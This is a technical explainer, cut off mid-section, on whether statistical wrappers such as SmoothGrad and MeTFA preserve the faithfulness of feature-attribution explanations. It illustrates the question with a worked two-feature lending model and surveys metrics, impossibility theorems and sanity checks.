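# Statistical Wrappers for Explanation Methods and Whether They Preserve Faithfulness

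## Explanation methods, wrappers and the meaning of faithfulness

An explanation method is a procedure that takes a trained model and one of its inputs and estimates which parts of the input mattered to the output. The most common kind returns an attribution, a vector with one score for each input feature, such as a column in a table, a word in a sentence or a pixel in an image. A wrapper is a procedure that runs an explanation method, often many times, and returns an averaged attribution, error bars, a shortlist of features or a certificate of stability, without retraining the model.

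Wrappers exist because raw attributions are unstable. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) shows two runs of LIME, a popular method, that give different maps for the same image, and gradient-based maps can differ drastically between near-identical images. Averaging the scores reduces this instability, and error bars make it visible. But a more stable map may still be wrong about the model. Researchers call accuracy about the model faithfulness, and a wrapper does harm if it makes the map cleaner but less faithful.

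### Scoring the features of a small classifier

Take a lender's model with two inputs, income x₁ and savings x₂, each scaled so that 1 is this applicant's value and 0 is none. Its output is the probability that the applicant repays:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.2x₁x₂

The output is 1 for the applicant at (1, 1), 0.6 with income alone, 0.2 with savings alone, and 0 with neither. The product term adds 0.2 only when both are present, and explanation methods differ in how they divide such shared amounts between features. An attribution for this applicant is a pair of scores (φ₁, φ₂). Most methods also need a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of features. Here the baseline is (0, 0); for images it is often a black picture.

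The simplest explainer is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly. At (1, 1) it is (0.8, 0.4). The gradient depends only on how the model behaves very near the input, so it can miss a feature's effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable network whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the only feature gets no credit even though it alone produced the output.

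Integrated Gradients, which the same paper introduced, repairs this by adding up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the applicant this gives (0.7, 0.3). The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 gradient calls.

Grad-CAM explains convolutional image networks, whose inner layers hold stacks of small maps (channels), each responding to some visual pattern. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, then sums the weighted channels into one coarse heatmap. The lender's model has no convolutional layers, so Grad-CAM cannot explain it.

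LIME needs no access to the model's internals. It draws random variants of the input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients become the scores. For images, it switches whole patches of similar pixels on and off. If LIME weighted all four on-off combinations of income and savings equally, its coefficients would be 0.7 and 0.3. With many features, it can only sample the combinations, which is why two runs give different scores.

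SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. It adds features one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each feature its average contribution. Income adds 0.6 when it comes first and 0.8 when it comes second, so it gets 0.7, and savings gets 0.3. Integrated Gradients gives the same values in this example, but the two methods can disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), Sundararajan and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change to x₁ while the Shapley rule splits it evenly. They concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

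The last of the base explainers is random masking. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) multiplies an image by thousands of random masks, runs the model on every masked copy, and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that left it visible. If each feature is kept half the time in the lender's model, income scores 0.8 (the average of 0.6 and 1) and savings scores 0.6 (the average of 0.2 and 1). The ranking of these scores is informative, but their size is much less so, because they are average outputs and not contributions. A third input with no influence on the model would still score 0.45.

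Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no method is free of assumptions, because each one builds in a choice of baseline, path, perturbations or what counts as an absent feature. They cite work by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between different methods' explanations of the same prediction. A wrapper inherits all the assumptions of the explainer it wraps.

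### What a wrapper does to an explanation

A base explainer is a function Φ that takes a model f and an input x and returns scores φ = Φ(f, x). A wrapper takes Φ and returns a new explainer that accepts the same f and x. The new explainer's output depends on which of three actions the wrapper performs.

Suppose an explanation scores income 0.7 and savings 0.3. A wrapper can annotate these scores, leaving them unchanged but attaching an interval, a p-value or a stability certificate. It can select features, returning income and dropping savings. Or it can replace the scores with new ones, say 0.68 and 0.33, as SmoothGrad does when it averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Some wrappers do several of these at once. MeTFA, which Gan and colleagues propose, marks features as significantly important or unimportant, computes a confidence interval for each score, and produces a smoothed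 map that replaces the original. Anyone making a claim about MeTFA's faithfulness therefore has to specify which output they mean.

LIME and random masking are model-agnostic explainers, meaning they work with any model, because they need only its inputs and outputs. A wrapper is method-agnostic if it works with any explanation method, which is how Gan and colleagues use the term. A method-agnostic wrapper still has the model requirements of the method it wraps, so using one with Grad-CAM requires a convolutional network.

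A wrapper that can be applied to any explanation method does not necessarily improve every method. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) proposes a smoothing step for finished attribution maps and reports significant gains for only some methods.

Some procedures accept any explanation method but do not meet the definition of a wrapper. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes DASH, which averages scores from LIME, Integrated Gradients or any other feature-level method over separately trained models. The test with LIME used 30 models. The average describes what those models have in common, so it does not explain a decision made by the one model in use.

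### Faithfulness, stability and plausibility

The usual informal definition, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes to Jacovi and Goldberg, is that a faithful explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. Because that is hard to measure directly, the paper makes one part of its own definition testable by requiring the scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes under a stated family of interventions. Most faithfulness tests work similarly, by altering the input and comparing the model's response with what the explanation predicts.

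Stability is a different property, and it comes in two forms. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review that sorts the metrics of 362 publications into 41 groups, separate continuity (similar inputs get similar explanations) from consistency (repeated runs give the same explanation). LIME's varying maps are a failure of consistency. For continuity a common measure is max-sensitivity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define as the largest change in the explanation within a radius r of the input:

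max over ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖

Low max-sensitivity is good only up to a point. An explainer that returned (0.5, 0.5) for every applicant would have a max-sensitivity of exactly zero and would be useless, as Yeh and colleagues also observe. If the model's behaviour changes abruptly near an input, a faithful explanation may have to change abruptly too, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, so not every change in an explanation is noise. The problem is explanations that change faster than the model they describe, as raw gradients often do.

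An explanation is plausible when it matches what people expect. Suppose a network labels a photograph "car" largely because of the road. A heatmap that highlights the road is then faithful, but it will score poorly on a test that compares it with a box drawn around the car. Petsiuk and colleagues use this case to argue against grading explanations by human annotation. Judging heatmaps by eye has the same problem. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a person who sees an odd heatmap cannot tell whether the explanation or the model failed, and that a bad explanation of a bad model can produce a sensible-looking heatmap. This matters especially for wrappers because smoothing nearly always makes a heatmap look better.

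### Measuring faithfulness on two features

Infidelity, also from Yeh and colleagues, puts a number on the gap between what the scores predict and what the model does. Let I be a random perturbation which one subtracts from the input. Then

infidelity = E[(Iᵀφ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The term Iᵀφ is the output change that the attribution predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change in the model's output. A smaller difference between the two is better.

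For the applicant, let the perturbation I remove income, savings or both, each with probability one third. The true drops in output are 0.8, 0.4 and 1. Integrated Gradients has scores (0.7, 0.3), which predict drops of 0.7, 0.3 and 1. Its squared errors are therefore 0.01, 0.01 and 0, and its infidelity is 0.0067. The gradient, (0.8, 0.4), is exact for the two single removals but overshoots by 0.2 on the joint one, so its infidelity is 0.0133. No pair of scores has zero infidelity, because a sum of two fixed numbers cannot reproduce the product term. The best pair is about (0.73, 0.33), with an infidelity of 0.0044.

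An infidelity figure is close to meaningless without its perturbation distribution, because the choice of perturbation can change which explanation scores best. The gradient would be perfect and Integrated Gradients would not if features were only removed one at a time, but using only joint removal would reverse this. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that gradients are optimal for vanishingly small changes to one feature, and that Shapley values, once divided by the inputs, are optimal for a particular distribution over subsets of features.

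The calculation can also go wrong because of units. The formula multiplies each score by the size of the perturbation, so the scores must be per unit of the feature, but Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores already include a multiplication by the distance from the baseline. In the example that distance is 1, so the two kinds of score are equal. If income had been entered as 50 (thousands), Integrated Gradients would still give it 0.7, and using 0.7 in the formula with I = 50 would predict that a probability falls by 35, which is impossible. The score must first be divided by 50, which gives 0.014 per unit.

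The deletion test uses only the order of the scores, not their size. It removes features from the highest score to the lowest, plots the model's output after each removal, and measures the area under the curve. A smaller area is better because it means the output dropped faster. If income is removed first, the model's output for the applicant goes from 1 to 0.2 to 0, which gives an area of 0.35 by straight-line interpolation. If savings is removed first, the output goes from 1 to 0.6 to 0, and the area is 0.55. The insertion test instead adds features to an empty input, again from the highest score to the lowest, and a larger area is better. The area is 0.55 if income is added first and 0.35 if savings is added first.

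On images, the result depends on how "removed" is defined. Petsiuk and colleagues paint removed regions in a constant colour for deletion, but for insertion they start from a blurred copy of the image, because a classifier can label an oval patch on a plain canvas as a balloon. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), the deletion test also favours sharp maps, while the insertion test favours spread-out ones.

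Multiplying the Integrated Gradients scores by ten changes them from (0.7, 0.3) to (7, 3) but keeps their order, so the deletion curve stays the same. The predicted drops become 7, 3 and 10, against true drops of 0.8, 0.4 and 1, and infidelity rises from 0.0067 to about 42.

| Attribution | Income | Savings | Infidelity | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, SHAP | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0067 | 0.35 |
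| Gradient | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0133 | 0.35 |
| Constant scores | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0333 | 0.35 or 0.55 (tie) |
| Random masking | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0667 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients × 10 | 7 | 3 | 42.07 | 0.35 |

On infidelity, the constant scores do better than random masking, even though they carry no information about the applicant. Random masking ranks the features correctly but gets the scale wrong, and infidelity penalizes errors of scale. Whether the wrong scale is a fault depends on how the scores are used. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) ties the meaning of a score's size and sign to completeness, the requirement that scores add up to the change in output, and (7, 3) adds up to ten times that change. The error doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know which feature came first.

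This matters in practice because wrappers often rescale scores. MeTFA, for example, takes scores between 0 and 1. Dividing (0.7, 0.3) by its largest entry gives roughly (1, 0.43), which leaves the deletion curve unchanged but multiplies the infidelity by about eleven before the wrapper applies any statistics.

When the explanation is a set of features S instead of a full vector, two other tests apply, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* credits to DeYoung and colleagues (2020). Sufficiency is the drop in output, f(x) − f(x_S), when we keep the selected features and set the rest to the baseline, so a smaller value is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when we set the selected features to the baseline and keep the rest. A large drop is good here because it means the selection left out little of importance. Selecting income gives a sufficiency of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and a comprehensiveness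 of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Selecting savings gives 0.8 and 0.4, which is worse on both tests.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) uses "sufficiency" in a second sense, for the probability that another input to which the same explanation applies also gets the same label. If "contains a zebra" explains one prediction of savannah, sufficiency is how often other pictures with zebras get that prediction. It is measured over a population of real inputs, and a subset can do well on it but badly on the removal test.

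### Three meanings of "preserves faithfulness"

A statement that a wrapper preserves faithfulness can mean that the map is identical before and after, that some faithfulness metric is no worse on average over a test set, or that the metric is no worse on each input. An identical map guarantees the per-input claim for every metric, and a per-input guarantee implies the average one, but neither implication holds in reverse.

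A wrapper can improve faithfulness on average while making it worse for individual inputs. Suppose two applicants have explanations with infidelities of 0.02 and 0.10, and a wrapper that replaces scores changes both to 0.05. The average infidelity falls from 0.06 to 0.05, so the wrapper passes a test based on the average. But the first applicant's infidelity has more than doubled, and the improved average doesn't help that applicant if they are contesting a refusal.

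Most published claims are about averages. Yeh and colleagues report that smoothing lowered the average infidelity of gradient maps on ImageNet photographs from 0.25 to 0.24, but faithfulness could still have fallen on many individual images. Gan and colleagues write in their abstract that MeTFA improves stability "while maintaining the faithfulness of the original method". Later they say that it slightly affects faithfulness on the original input and significantly increases "robust" faithfulness, a set of metrics they designed to cover noisy neighbours of the input as well. These two results use different metrics, and the abstract's claim of "maintaining" faithfulness holds only if a small change counts as no change.

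Both metric-based meanings also depend on which metric is used. For example, the multiplication by ten preserves faithfulness exactly on every input if faithfulness is measured by deletion.

Whether selecting features changes the explanation depends on what the wrapper does with the other scores. If it highlights income and leaves the whole map on view, the map is unchanged and the highlight is an annotation. If it discards savings, a reader will probably take the missing score as zero, and the infidelity of (0.7, 0) is 0.0867, thirteen times that of the full map. Brevity may justify the higher infidelity, and sufficiency is a better test of that than infidelity, but the explanation is no longer the same one.

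Annotation meets the strictest meaning by construction, because it leaves the scores unchanged and so cannot affect any faithfulness metric computed from them. This guarantee is weak, since intervals drawn from a random number generator would preserve the map equally well. In the random masking example, a wrapper that uses enough masks reports 0.6 ± 0.01 for savings. The interval is correct for the average output when savings stay visible. But removing savings lowers this applicant's output by 0.4, which is far outside the interval, so a reader who takes the narrow interval as a precise estimate of the effect of savings is mistaken. Evaluating an annotating wrapper therefore requires checking which quantity the interval or p-value refers to, and whether that quantity concerns the model's behaviour or only the explainer's repeatability.

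## Deciding what the wrapper's guarantee should be about

An interval around an attribution score describes how much the score varies, so its meaning depends on what the wrapper allowed to vary. With a fixed model, input and baseline, Integrated Gradients returns the same score on every run, so there is no spread to report. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer, 2025) treats an explanation as a function of the input, the explainer's parameters and the model's weights, any of which can change. The choice of data is a fourth source of variation.

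### What can vary, and what question it answers

LIME and random masking draw random samples, so their scores change between runs. For the lender's model, f(x₁, x₂) = 0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.2x₁x₂, and the applicant at (1, 1), random masking averages outputs of 0.2 and 1 for savings. These outputs have a standard deviation of 0.4, so the average has a standard error of 0.04 over 100 masks that keep savings and 0.01 over 1,600. An interval based on this standard error shows how much the score is likely to change in another run. Using more masks narrows the interval but brings the score no closer to the effect of savings on the model.

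Noise in the input raises a different question, which is whether an applicant with slightly different figures would get the same explanation. Chiaburu and colleagues use derivatives to approximate how much the scores would vary. If each feature has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the covariance of the scores is about σ²JJᵀ, where J holds the derivative of every score with respect to every feature. The gradient of the lender's model is (0.6 + 0.2x₂, 0.2 + 0.2x₁), so σ = 0.1 gives each score a standard deviation of 0.02. More runs give a more precise estimate of this spread but don't reduce it.

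The two sources are easy to mix up in practice. Chiaburu and colleagues observe that the spread of LIME and KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) stops falling once the input noise is small enough, and they attribute the remaining spread to the explainers' own sampling. An interval from such an experiment can therefore reflect both sources, so it doesn't cleanly measure either one.

Uncertainty about the weights concerns models that the lender could have trained but did not deploy. Suppose a second training run produces 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₁x₂. This applicant still gets an output of 1, but Integrated Gradients now gives (0.6, 0.4) instead of (0.7, 0.3). Each explanation is correct for its own model, but their average, (0.65, 0.35), is correct for neither. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) trained models on data from online courses with five random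 seeds, explained predictions for 100 students per course, and found large differences in feature importance between the seeds. Chiaburu and colleagues imitate retraining with less computation by adding noise to the weights of the last layer. Sarpong and Commey consider it an open problem to find a principled way of carrying training uncertainty into an attribution.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, a ranking of them cannot always be faithful, stable and complete. This is because many models can fit the data about equally well while relying on different features. If one model relies more on income and another more on savings, a ranking that stays the same for both must either be wrong about one model or leave the two features unordered. Someone contesting a refusal needs the ranking for the model used in their case, even if another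 training run would have reversed that ranking.

The choice of data affects the explanation in two ways. Training on new data changes the model's weights. The data also supply the baseline, and changing the baseline alters the explanation even when the model stays the same. If the lender compares the applicant with someone who has no income and savings of 0.5, Integrated Gradients gives (0.75, 0.15). An interval over baselines shows how much the explanation depends on whom the applicant is compared with, but more computation cannot determine which comparison is right.

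### A constant explanation has perfect intervals

The constant explainer, which returns (0.5, 0.5) for every applicant, has zero sensitivity and zero-width intervals. None of the four sources of variation (reruns, noise, retraining and new baselines) changes its output, so its standard error is zero, and the usual 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, has no width. The interval always contains the quantity it estimates, which is the explainer's average output. But the explanation's infidelity is five times that of Integrated Gradients, and a model that ignored income would get the same scores and the same interval.

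High sensitivity is more informative than low sensitivity. Yeh and colleagues show that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model around some input, its infidelity must be large at some point nearby. Low sensitivity doesn't guarantee low infidelity, because the constant explanation has zero sensitivity and can still have large infidelity.

Zero-width intervals also occur with real explainers. Chiaburu and colleagues trained a small network on a table of car data, using ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, with a constant gradient within each piece, so small input noise produced no variance in the gradient map. This zero does carry information about the model, because it comes from the model's gradients. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues,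 2025) proves that an explanation can become informative when its provider attests that it holds throughout a neighbourhood and not just at one point. But it would be a mistake to extend that information beyond the neighbourhood.

### Two models, one explanation

An output-only wrapper uses only the base explainer's outputs. SmoothGrad is an example, since it never compares its averaged gradients with how the model's output changes when a feature is removed. A model-querying wrapper also runs the model on altered inputs to check or adjust the explanation. Only a model-querying wrapper can guarantee faithfulness without relying on properties of the base explainer or assumptions about the model.

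Suppose the base explainer returns identical scores for two models, f and g, at every point where an output-only wrapper runs it. The wrapper then has identical data in both cases and returns the same attribution φ. For a perturbation I, let a = Iᵀφ be the change that φ predicts, and let b = f(x) − f(x − I) and c = g(x) − g(x − I) be the changes in the two models. Whatever the value of a,

(a − b)² + (a − c)² ≥ (b − c)²/2

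The left side is smallest when a lies halfway between b and c, and each term then equals (b − c)²/4. Averaging over the perturbations turns the left side into a sum of infidelities:

infidelity of φ for f + infidelity of φ for g ≥ ½ E[(b − c)²]

If the models respond differently to the perturbations, their infidelities cannot both be small. At least one must be a quarter or more of the mean squared difference between their responses. A wrapper that adds random noise does not avoid this bound, because φ then has the same distribution for both models and the bound holds on average.

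For a concrete pair, take f(x) = min(x, 1) and g(x) = 1 at the input x = 2. Every gradient within distance 1 of the input is zero for both functions. A wrapper that averages gradients inside that radius returns a score of 0 with an interval from 0 to 0, whichever function it is explaining. (Gaussian noise has no such cutoff, so a few noisy copies would fall below 1 and lift the average for f slightly above zero.) Moving the input to 0 lowers f by 1 and leaves g unchanged. The perturbation has size 2, so a score φ predicts a drop of 2φ:

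| Score φ | Predicted drop | Infidelity for f | Infidelity for g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No score does well for both, and more samples would not help, because all of them are zero.

Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 does distinguish these two functions, giving 1 for f and 0 for g, but it fails to distinguish some others. Let k be a function that stays at 0 until x = 0.5, rises steadily to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. Integrated Gradients gives both f and k a score of 1 at every point within distance 1 of x = 2, including x = 2 itself. Moving the input from 2 to 0.5 lowers f by 0.5 and k by 1, so the two infidelities for that perturbation add up to at least 0.125.

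The argument rules out a guarantee of faithfulness that rests on the outputs alone. It does not show that wrapping made anything worse, because the raw gradient at x = 2 is also zero and averaging preserved it exactly.

Assumptions about the model can supply the information that the outputs lack, by excluding one member of the pair. If the lender knew that the model was linear, a gradient of zero would mean that it was constant. Günther and colleagues generalize this idea. They take all the functions in some class that agree with the model's prediction at a point, keep those that also share its explanation there, and ask whether the remaining set is less complex, as measured by how well its functions can fit random labels. Learning the gradient at one point does not reduce the complexity for differentiable functions in general, but it does for functions with small gradients and low curvature.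 SHAP values are likewise uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. These conditions are hardest to meet for large neural networks, the models that people most want explained.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a result of this kind for every base explainer that is complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. An explainer is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

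A user might want to know whether a loan model's output rises or falls as income increases near the applicant's value, and have only the attribution to decide from. By the theorem, any decision rule's probability of recognizing a rising model and its probability of recognizing a falling one add up to at most 1 in the worst case over models, a total that a coin toss already achieves.

Given any behaviour near x and any desired score, the proof constructs a model that has both by changing the function away from x, where the baseline lies. For example, with one feature and a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives a score of 1 at x = 2 to every smooth function with f(0) = 0 and f(2) = 1, whether the function is rising or falling at 2.

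The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around x, and the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviours in question with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this, but linear models do not.

The result is also a worst-case one, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks than on the constructed examples. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten retrained networks for each. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, then checked these predictions by running the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close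 to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but were also close to guessing on images. There is a proof that the plain gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the change in the feature is small enough.

The theorem concerns decisions based on the attribution at x alone, so it does not apply directly to every wrapper. A wrapper that collects complete attributions at neighbouring points can also detect how the model's output changes between them, because the scores at each point add up to the output there minus a constant. With one feature, for example, a rising function gets a higher score at 2.1 than at 2, and a falling function gets a lower one. To defeat such a wrapper, two models must agree throughout the region it samples, as f and k do.

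### What model queries buy and cost

A single model call at x = 0 can distinguish f from g, since f(0) = 0 and g(0) = 1. But even a thousand calls within distance 1 of x = 2 could not distinguish them, because both functions would return 1 every time.

When nobody knows where the models might differ, an assumption about smoothness can limit the search. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the model's output never changes faster than L times the change in its input. Their test draws n random values of a feature within a range of width r and checks whether the output moves. It never raises a false alarm about a model that ignores the feature. If the output changes by ε or more somewhere in the range, the test detects this with probability at least

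1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lr))ⁿ

The smoothness assumption is needed so that a change at one point extends over a region around it, which random samples can hit. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and r = 0.05, five calls give a detection probability of 92%. Testing ten features jointly takes roughly 20,000 calls to reach just over 90%, according to the paper, because the number of calls needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

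Estimating an average takes much less computation than searching for a worst case. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) propose a model-querying wrapper for explanations that select a set of features. It adds a few more features at random, runs the model, and records how often the predicted class stays the same. To estimate that proportion within ε, with failure probability p, it needs log(2/p)/(2ε²) samples, or 738 for ε = p = 0.05. This number does not depend on how many features there are, and the model does not have to be smooth. The wrapper establishes a fact about the model's behaviour, which no output-only wrapper could do. But it does not guarantee that the scores are faithful, because every selection of features passes if the model gives every input the same label.

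The same formula covers infidelity if the squared errors lie between 0 and 1. But a tolerance of 0.05 is too coarse for many comparisons. The gradient and Integrated Gradients, for example, differ by only 0.0067 on the lender's model. A tolerance of 0.005 would require about 74,000 calls by this formula, although fewer are enough when the errors vary little. The estimate also holds only for the perturbations that the wrapper draws.

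Checking explanations is harder for people outside the company that runs the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) studies auditors who collect a provider's predictions and explanations and check them for consistency. The number of queries they need depends on how local the explanations are, and it can be unreasonably large when there are many features.

### Faults that averaging and intervals inherit

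The two models in the argument need not be artificial. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the new heatmaps with the originals. Randomization destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change a great deal. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph, but the signs of their scores were scrambled.

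An output-only wrapper around Guided Backpropagation receives nearly the same maps from the trained network as from the random one, so its averages and intervals will be nearly the same too. Yeh and colleagues measured the effect of smoothing in a milder version of this check, randomizing only a network's last layer. When signs were ignored, the rank correlation between gradient maps before and after randomization was 0.57 without smoothing and 0.62 with it. When signs were included, smoothing lowered the correlation from 0.17 to 0.10. Smoothing therefore made the unsigned maps, which people usually look at, no more sensitive to the weights.

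The check is still used, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), and some wrappers turn it into a significance test against randomized models. But its result depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed the check on them. Passing also doesn't prove that a method is faithful, and Grad-CAM is a counterexample.

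In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built an image classifier that cannot use the bottom of its input. They took a standard network, VGG16, and permanently zeroed the weights connecting the lower part of its last convolutional maps to the layers that make the decision, so the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows (24% of the image) have no effect on the output. The network still learned to classify photographs well, with the right label among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

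They then made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen part. One set joined pieces of real photographs, and the other came from an image generator. For each heatmap they divided the norm of the unseen part (the square root of its summed squared scores) by the norm of the whole map. A correct map scores 0, and a uniform one would score 0.49. On the joined photographs, Grad-CAM averaged 0.227, and most related methods scored between 0.20 and 0.33. EigenCAM scored 0.517, no better than a uniform map. Results on the generated images were similar.

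This happens because Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight for the whole image. If a channel responds to fur and the network uses fur in the upper part, the channel's weight is positive, so the map also highlights fur in the unseen part. HiResCAM weights every position separately and scored exactly 0, but its maps were blank over 61% of the image, including areas that the network does use.

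Averaging over noisy copies cannot remove this error, because Grad-CAM's last step sets negative scores to zero, which leaves none to cancel the false positive scores. A narrow interval above zero would mean only that Grad-CAM highlights the region consistently. A few model calls would reveal the error, because the model's output stays the same no matter how one repaints the bottom 54 rows.

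## Averaging explanations over noisy copies of the input

Averaging explanations over noisy copies of an input can cancel much of the instability of raw gradients, but it cannot remove an error that appears in the explanation of every copy. SmoothGrad is the best-known wrapper that works this way. One early study found that it makes explanations more faithful, while another found that it often makes them less accurate.

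### Mean, mean square and variance

Smilkov and colleagues introduced the method in *SmoothGrad* (2017). It draws n random noise vectors ε₁, …, εₙ from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, adds each one to the input x, computes the gradient at every noisy copy, and averages the results. Two variants start from the same n gradients and summarize them differently. If gᵢ is the gradient for feature i, the three scores are:

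- SmoothGrad, the mean: (1/n) Σⱼ gᵢ(x + εⱼ)
- SmoothGrad-Squared, the mean square: (1/n) Σⱼ gᵢ(x + εⱼ)²
- VarGrad, the variance: (1/n) Σⱼ (gᵢ(x + εⱼ) − mean)²

The mean square equals the squared mean plus the variance, so SmoothGrad-Squared is the square of the SmoothGrad score plus the VarGrad score. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are therefore nearly equal when the gradients average to close to zero. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) write in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that this seems to happen for many images. They add that SmoothGrad-Squared is missing from the original SmoothGrad paper but is the default in its published code.

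The lender's model, f(x₁, x₂) = 0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.2x₁x₂, shows how different the three summaries can be. For the applicant at (1, 1), with σ = 0.1, many noisy copies, and infidelity measured by removing income, savings or both as before:

| Explanation | Income | Savings | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.013 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.013 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.6404 | 0.1604 | 0.041 |
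| VarGrad | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.60 |

SmoothGrad changes nothing here, because this model's slopes vary linearly with the inputs and the noise averages to zero. VarGrad gives income and savings the same tiny score, since it measures how much a slope varies, not how steep it is. VarGrad's infidelity is about the same as that of an all-zero explanation. SmoothGrad-Squared still ranks income first, but its scores are squared slopes. Taking the square root restores their scale but not their sign.

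All three procedures accept other explainers in place of the gradient. *SmoothGrad* applies the averaging to Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, and judges the results by how coherent the maps look. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups SmoothGrad with NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the model's weights instead of the input, and FusionGrad, which combines the two. Adding noise to the weights, like retraining, averages explanations over models other than the deployed one.

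Averaging and differentiating can happen in either order, so for plain gradients the SmoothGrad map is the gradient of a blurred model, f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)], which outputs the average of f over noisy copies of its input. Yeh and colleagues make the same observation. Apart from sampling error, the map describes the local behaviour of f_σ exactly, so its faithfulness to f depends on how well f_σ approximates f.

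### Choosing the noise and the number of copies

The survey *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) gives the usual recommendation of setting σ to between 10% and 20% of the gap between the largest and smallest pixel values, or 0.1 to 0.2 for pixels that run from 0 to 1. This recommendation is based on which maps looked sharpest, so there is no reason to expect the same range to minimize infidelity.

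Noise can also push values out of their valid range. Half the noisy copies of a black pixel are darker than black, and such inputs never occurred in the model's training data. *AdaptGrad* (2024) calls the resulting error inherent noise and reports that it accounts for as much as 12.62% of SmoothGrad's maps. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) advises keeping every copy within bounds. Clipping does this, but the noise on a black pixel can then only brighten it, so the copies are no longer centred on the original image. The problem is worse in tabular data, where noise can produce negative savings or a fractional number of dependants.

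Averaging over more copies reduces sampling error but takes more computation. If the gradients for a feature have standard deviation s, the average over n copies has a standard error of s/√n, which is 0.26s for the 15 copies that Hooker and colleagues used and 0.07s for the 200 that Yeh and colleagues used. Each copy needs a full run of the base explainer, so Integrated Gradients with 25 steps takes 375 gradient calls per image with 15 copies.

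### What the smoothing theorems prove

Yeh and colleagues prove two theorems about smoothed explanations that hold for any base explainer Φ. Let k(x, z) be the weight that the wrapper gives to the explanation at a neighbouring input z. The weights sum to 1 and depend only on the difference between x and z. Theorem 4.1 states that smoothing cannot make max-sensitivity worse than its local average:

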